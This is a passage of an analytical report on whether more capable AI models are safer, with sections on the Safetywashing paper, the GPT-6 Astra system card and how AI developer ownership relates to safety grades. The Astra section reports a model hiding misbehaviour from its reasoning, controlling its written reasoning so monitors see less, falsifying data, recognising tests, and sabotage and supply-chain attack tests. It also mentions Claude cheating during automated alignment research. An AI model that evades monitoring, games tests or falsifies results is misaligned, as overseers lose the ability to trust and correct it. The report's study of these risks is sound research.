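The experiment supports the claim that more capable models make alignment research easier, but it does not show that a researcher has to work at a frontier lab to do it. A university could repeat most of this work, because Opus 4.8 is on sale to the public and Anthropic published the software. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for two days would cost less than $1,000, not including the chips.

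Anthropic's inside access mattered more in a second test. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker model might help align its successor. But Sonnet chose its methods by how well they did on the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the final score, so the result may overstate how well it did.

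*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect worse results on problems that have no reliable score. If people judge the research, AI systems will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. Copies of a model may also share a blind spot, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had tests partly for this reason. Claude would have no score to improve if nobody had thought to measure a dangerous behaviour.

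### How safety tests can measure capability

Developers often report that a new model is both more capable and safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, examined how far these were separate achievements by comparing dozens of models on tests of safety and general ability.

They first gave every model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated a weighted sum for each model:

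capability score = (weight 1 × result 1) + (weight 2 × result 2) + … + (weight 12 × result 12)

The weights came from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that captures as much of the difference between models as possible in one score per model. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety test, where a higher result always meant safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

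| Safety test | What a high result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
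| Weapons knowledge (biology) | Knows little that would help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and report its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". Their examples included Google DeepMind, which had reported scores on a social bias test as a safety result even though high scores mostly reflected general ability.

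The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that used the Brier score to compare two models could mistake the more knowledgeable model for the better-calibrated one.

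Ren and colleagues concluded that increasing capability alone does not improve safety. They are right about overall risk, but an improvement that correlates with capability can still be valuable. If larger models repeat fewer dangerous falsehoods, their users benefit, even though the developer deserves no special credit for safety work. The result on weapons is less surprising than it looks, because greater knowledge of biology includes more that could be misused.

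The correlations describe models available in 2024, and better training can change them. Among those models, the more capable ones were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much more resistant than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Capability may have made those techniques easier to develop, but OpenAI still had to apply them.

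### Astra's better behaviour and harder-to-read reasoning

Astra is a good test of whether more capable models behave better, because OpenAI published evidence for and against this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue the same conversations while another AI system imitated the software around them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

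Astra also recognised more often that it might be in a test. Its written reasoning suggested this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is encouraging, but the check misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down.

Outside evaluations also had mixed results. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo considered such low rates weak evidence, because Astra often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for testing. In UK AISI's simulations of attacks on software suppliers, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, so many of the attacks may have depended on vague instructions.

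OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning had become a much poorer guide to what the model was doing. Astra tended to write less of it and to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. It could also control what it wrote. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to change their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Among passages of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. After being told not to think about a question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

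Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra may rarely try to without being told. When OpenAI asked it to sabotage a project secretly, a specialised monitor that could see all its actions almost always caught it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, which fits what Google DeepMind's researchers had found with earlier models. But Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning now reveals less.

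OpenAI did not know why the model had gained more control over its reasoning, but it was fairly confident that Astra's design was not responsible. Outside experts still worried about the design, which reportedly runs information through the same parts of the model repeatedly and could let future models do more of their thinking unseen. Fortune (2026) reported that they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

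The problem could spread to automated alignment research. Anthropic thought it had caught most of Claude Opus 4.8's cheating because the model still tended to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, and warned that future models might not. A more capable model could then do better research but be harder to trust.

### Whether capability makes a developer safer

A more capable model gives its developer better tools but also makes the developer's job harder. OpenAI had to encrypt copies of Astra, restrict its use inside the company and monitor everything it did with software tools, because the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. A developer with a weaker model could do without most of these precautions. If the stronger developer gets only some of them right, it may be more dangerous than the weaker one, even with much better safety researchers.

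Alignment work may also fall behind as models improve. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. They warned that some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Developers can often measure capability gains more easily, so they could keep making models more powerful while safety researchers waited for results.

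One clear advantage of a technical lead is that it can give a developer time. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, whereas Google was under pressure to catch up when Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. But the leading developers are so close together that a lead may last only weeks, and it helps safety only if the people who control releases are willing to spend that time on it.

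## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Executives at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic normally decide how much time to spend on safety before a release. The companies differ in who can overrule those executives. The grades in the table come from the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Developer | Owner or controlling voter | Release authority | Has a safety body stopped something costly? | Safety staff after a change of control | Index grade |
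|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's executives; the approving body has no public name | No public case | Google moved the responsibility team to its public-policy division weeks after Hassabis stepped down | C |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Zuckerberg, in the last resort | No public case; Zuckerberg says Meta delayed a Muse model | Control has not changed | D+ |
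| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Musk, by default | No public case | Musk stayed in charge; three safety staff had announced their departures before the sale | F |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive or a designee; a Foundation committee can halt a release | No public case; management seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra itself | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team six months after Altman's return | C |
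| Anthropic | A trust for most board seats, the founders for most other votes | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2024 policy | No public case; the company paused some risky training | No publicly known effect | C+ |

None of the five developers has publicly described a safety body stopping a costly launch that management wanted. This may be because the safety bodies are weak, or because executives drop risky plans before a committee has to vote. So far, developers under a trust or nonprofit do not visibly differ on this point from those under a parent company or controlling founder.

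Safety staff ended up in a weaker position after a change at the top of both Google DeepMind, a subsidiary, and OpenAI, which was under a nonprofit. Google's change was in leadership, not ownership, and neither case proves that the models became more dangerous. But both fit the fear that whoever gains power will reorganise the safety teams.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

Having no parent company does not by itself make a developer safe. Mistral and DeepSeek have none, and both received an F in the Index, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored higher.

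Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The founders and private investors own the company. ASML was the largest investor in its 2025 funding round but did not become its parent.

Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and it got an F in five of the Index's six areas. It says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy, which scored 0.5 out of 10 based on the little information available to outsiders. It also builds AI for military customers but disclaims responsibility for how they use it. In its favour, Mistral releases the weights of several models, and there are no public reports of it punishing staff for raising concerns.

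DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was also founded in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, so for most of its history it seems to have had no outside investors pressing for a return, and therefore more financial freedom than OpenAI or Anthropic.

DeepSeek had no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy either. The Index's reviewers thought DeepSeek's grade mostly reflected what Chinese regulators require rather than the company's own choices, and they described leaving the most extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity". Unlike most developers, DeepSeek does publish some checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. These help outsiders study how a model's behaviour develops.

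DeepSeek and xAI are good evidence against the claim that independence from a parent company is enough for a good safety record. They are much weaker evidence on whether a trust or a nonprofit helps, because neither company has one. Liang could overrule DeepSeek's safety staff as easily as Musk could overrule xAI's. Among the nine graded companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a body above management with a public purpose and the power to appoint most of the board.

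### Average grades by type of owner

The averages below use the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a larger company | Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | 1.21 |
| No parent company | Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 1.32 |
| No parent company, leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.56 |
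| American owner | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.78 |
| Chinese or European owner | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.64 |

Companies without a parent scored 0.11 higher on average, roughly a third of the step from a C to a C+. But without Anthropic and OpenAI, the independent companies averaged less than half as much as the companies with parents. The median, which is less sensitive to a few high scores, is also higher for companies with parents, at about 1.1 against 0.88.

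The result also depends on whether xAI counts as independent. SpaceX had owned it for only four months when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, so most of the failures that led to its F happened before the acquisition. Counting xAI as independent would reverse the order, with an average of 1.40 for companies with parents and 1.21 for the others.

The companies' scores differ far more by country than by ownership. The gap between the American companies and the rest is 1.15 points, about ten times the gap between companies with and without a parent company. This shows how easily another difference between the companies could obscure the effect of ownership, though it doesn't mean that nationality causes safety.

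Comparing these grades with ownership is also partly circular, because the Index gives credit for a legal structure that puts safety first. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from having a trust, and that part is not evidence that the trust works.

The "current harms" area is a better test because it mostly concerns how models behave and what has gone wrong. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, well above Meta's D-. Converting the letters to points gives an average of 1.4 for companies without a parent and 1.1 for those with one. Anthropic and OpenAI again account for the whole advantage.

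### Other explanations for the grades

Ownership can appear to matter more or less than it does when another factor affects both ownership and safety, or happens to differ between the groups. At least five such confounding factors could be present here.

Founders' motives are probably the most important factor. Anthropic's founders wanted to build a careful company and designed a trust to help keep it careful. They might have run it just as carefully under an ordinary legal form, in which case the trust is a result of their caution rather than its cause. Founders' motives could also explain why Google DeepMind scores higher than other subsidiaries, since its founders were worried about AGI long before Google bought the company. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of advanced AI and would be unlikely to spend heavily on reducing them under any owner.

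The companies also differ in age. All three that received an F started in 2023, while DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Older developers have had more time to hire safety researchers and write policies. They also started before ChatGPT made AI an obvious way to get rich, so they may have attracted people with other motives. Age isn't enough to earn a good grade, though, since Meta has had an AI lab since 2013.

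A developer with weaker models has less reason to test whether those models could build a weapon or escape human control, but it still loses marks in the Index for not testing. When the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. The Institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of its continued investment. A low grade for risk assessment may be fair if DeepSeek catches up quickly, but it exaggerates the danger from the models DeepSeek had at the time.

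Revenue pays for safety teams, outside testers and the lawyers who write safety frameworks. A small company might neglect all three because it lacks the money rather than because it is reckless. But Meta and Alibaba are rich and still scored badly, so being able to afford good safety work doesn't seem to make a company likely to do it.

The effect of national law is harder to separate from that of other factors. All five American companies have published safety frameworks, while none of the other four has. California now has a disclosure law, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before it existed. Chinese developers must register their algorithms, assess their models' security before launch and label AI-generated content. Regulators can fine them up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or suspend their services. But China has no binding national rules on the most extreme risks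 of advanced models, and the Institute acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Strict law isn't enough by itself, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union.

With nine companies and at least five rival explanations, comparing averages cannot isolate the effect of ownership. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced a similar problem when he compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but those cases also had weaker institutions, and he could not tell which mattered. He concluded that six cases could suggest patterns but not establish causes. He also checked his results with and without the most contentious case, and listed in advance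 the findings that would prove him wrong. A check like the first one weakens the claim that independence brings safety, because removing two of the nine companies reverses the result.

### Changes within a single lab

Comparing a lab with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its founding date and country stay the same. The ideal case would be a lab that changed owner while everything else stayed as it was. No such case exists in AI, but several events come close enough to be useful.

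Google's absorption of DeepMind Health in 2018 is one of the clearest cases. The app and the hospitals stayed the same, but there were no longer any independent reviewers. This is strong evidence that a parent company can remove oversight it finds inconvenient or unnecessary. There is no public comparison of patients' care before and after, so the case is not evidence that they became less safe.

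The 2026 transfer of Google DeepMind's responsibility team could eventually provide more evidence, because Google publishes a safety report with each major model. If later reports are shorter than the one on Gemini 4 Argon, or include fewer results that reflect badly on Google, the transfer will seem a more likely cause.

Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+ in half a year under the same owner, which gives a rough idea of how much a grade can move for reasons other than a change of ownership. The 0.11 gap between companies with and without a corporate parent is smaller than that rise.

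SpaceX's purchase of xAI is weak evidence of how a parent company affects a lab, because Musk was in charge before and after. The fall in xAI's grade is better evidence of what can happen when nobody inside a company can say no to its founder.

OpenAI has been through two changes of a different kind. In November 2023 the board tried to dismiss Altman and failed, and six months later the Superalignment team had been disbanded. This order fits the idea that the old board had protected safety work. However, OpenAI had announced the team only four months before the attempted dismissal, so the team might have struggled to get computing power under the old board too.

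The second change was the restructuring of October 2025, after which OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. The restructuring may have contributed, but the drop was small and could be due to changes in the grading. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

Anthropic is the only developer whose safety-minded body gained power. Its trust has been able to elect a majority of the board since February 2026, the same month the company dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ both before and after that month. Anthropic had the best score in every area in December 2025, but by July 2026 OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment.

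This is mild evidence against the idea that giving a trust more votes quickly makes a developer more careful. But it covers only a few months, and a good trust might help mainly by discouraging bad proposals that outsiders never hear about. The trust already had some influence in 2025, when the Institute noted signs of decline at Anthropic, including a move to train on users' conversations by default.

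### What happened when ownership changed in other industries

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other things change at the same time. Economists have a better method when some businesses in an industry change hands and similar ones do not. They subtract one group's change from the other's, in what they call a difference-in-differences design:

estimated effect = (change at businesses that were sold) − (change at businesses that were not)

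If accidents fell by three a year at the sold businesses and by two at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be one fewer accident a year. The subtraction removes trends that affect the whole industry, such as better equipment. It works only if accidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales.

#### American nuclear power plants

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used this method to study the sale of 48 of America's 103 nuclear reactors by utilities to independent power producers, which began in the late 1990s. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity on a competitive market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety to save money.

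Hausman compared unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. She found that safety at the sold reactors had not worsened relative to the others and had probably improved, even as the sold reactors generated more electricity. She argued that a reactor, once built, is very profitable to run but earns nothing while it is shut. The new owners lost a great deal of money whenever a safety problem stopped production, so they had a reason to improve maintenance. The old utilities had less to lose because they could recover their costs from customers.

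The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did no visible harm, which still contradicts the policymakers' fears.

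Hausman also pointed out that researchers cannot measure the most important risk, a catastrophic accident, and have to assume that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. She thought the result depended on a strict regulator that could shut unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close. The study is also limited as evidence about ownership because the pricing rules changed along with the owners. A new owner under the old rules might have behaved differently.

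#### Dialysis clinics

Patients whose kidneys have failed need dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood. Over twelve years, large chains bought more than 1,200 independent American dialysis clinics. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened next, using insurance records for nearly a million patients on Medicare, the government programme that pays for most dialysis in the US.

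The clinics quickly started to behave like the chains that had bought them. Doses of a profitable anaemia drug rose by 129%. Each employee looked after 11.7% more patients, and less-skilled technicians replaced some of the nurses. Patients became 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in a given month. New patients were 8.5% less likely to receive a transplant or join the waiting list in their first year, and their survival rate fell by 1.3% to 2.9%, depending on the period. Medicare paid 6.9% more for each treatment.

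Chains might have bought clinics whose patients were already getting sicker, so the researchers compared similar patients, and sometimes the same patient, at the same clinic before and after its sale. They also ruled out weaker competition as the cause, because the harm was just as large where the purchase left competition unchanged. Patients rarely switch clinics, mainly because travelling is difficult, so clinics with worse care lost little business.

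Eliason and colleagues concluded that the harm came mostly from the buyer's strategy. More than half of the extra profit came from the anaemia drug, which chains could buy more cheaply and Medicare paid for by the dose. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, they stressed that much depends on how such payments are designed. One of the two most prominent clinical measures of quality did improve, as patients became 1.8% more likely to have enough waste removed from their blood. Anybody who looked only at that measure would have thought the clinics were getting better.

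#### Nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually hope to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines how their ownership affected American nursing homes. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the more than 12,400 for-profit homes in the sample, according to Better Care Playbook's *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*.

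Nearly all for-profit nursing homes are run to make money, so comparing those owned by private equity with the others separates the effect of private equity from that of the ordinary profit motive. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) notes that the researchers could also rule out the effect of joining a chain, because private equity firms bought both independent homes and homes already in chains.

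Simply comparing deaths would still have been misleading, because the homes took healthier patients after the purchase. The researchers therefore used the distance between patients' addresses and private equity homes. People tend to choose a nearby home, and this distance probably has little to do with how ill they are, so using it is a little like assigning patients to homes at random.

On this basis, private equity ownership raised the death rate among short-stay patients by 11%, counting deaths during the stay and in the 90 days after it. If 10 in every 100 patients would otherwise have died, about 11 died under private equity ownership. Homes owned by private equity firms also had fewer nursing staff and complied less well with care standards.

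The estimate changed as the researchers revised their work, from 10% in a summary that the NBER, an American economic research organisation, published in April 2021, to 13% in a July 2021 draft and 11% in the final paper. It applies mainly to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Gupta and colleagues described the effects as nuanced, with harm to some patients rather than all.

### Why the studies disagree, and where AI developers fit

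In all three industries the new owners wanted to make money. This seems to have done no harm at nuclear plants, but it hurt patients at dialysis clinics and nursing homes. The reason is probably that a safety failure cost the owner of a nuclear plant more than it cost the owner of a clinic or nursing home.

A reactor operator that neglected maintenance could lose months of income, whereas the dialysis clinics kept their patients and earned more. In Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, Constantine Yannelis, one of the nursing-home researchers, said that owners had little incentive to keep patients alive, particularly when they were focused on short-term results.

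Failures were also easier to notice at nuclear plants, where an unexpected reactor shutdown is plain to see. When an elderly patient dies in a nursing home, the family usually cannot tell whether more nurses would have prevented the death, and researchers needed millions of records to detect the pattern. But measurement alone does not protect patients, since Medicare had the dialysis clinics' records throughout and kept paying them more.

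AI developers share some of these conditions with reactor operators. They sell expensive services around the clock, so withdrawing a flagship model would cost them a lot of revenue. A government can force a withdrawal, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5. A developer's customers can switch to a competitor much more easily than a dialysis patient can.

In most other respects, AI developers are more like the clinics. The break-ins of 2026 did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from selling their models, and the victims were mostly other organisations, not customers who could take their money elsewhere. No inspector has the nuclear regulator's access and powers. UK AISI cannot order a developer to do anything, and the yearly audits in Illinois do not start until 2028. Failures are also hard to count, because a developer that searches less will find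 fewer of them, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. An owner who rushes a release could therefore profit while other people bear most of the risk.

Hausman's warning about plants near closure may also apply to AI developers. A plant owner with no future income to protect has less reason to pay for repairs, and a developer that expected to run out of money would have less reason to pay for safety work. This is an argument for wealthy parent companies and patient investors, even if they have other faults.

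The clinics in the dialysis study got worse because they adopted the chains' existing practices, so a chain with better practices might have improved them. This suggests that before an AI developer is sold, examining how the buyer treats safety in its other businesses would be more useful than asking whether parent companies are good or bad in general.

There are far too few AI developers to repeat these studies on them. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, since OpenAI, a close competitor with similar models, expects to stay private until at least 2027. Researchers could compare the two companies before and after the listing on how long they test models before release, how much computing power their safety teams receive, and how quickly they disclose incidents. If Anthropic became less careful and OpenAI did not, the listing would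 be a plausible reason. A comparison of two companies could still easily mislead, particularly because OpenAI was changing its own safety practices in the same months, after the attack on Hugging Face.
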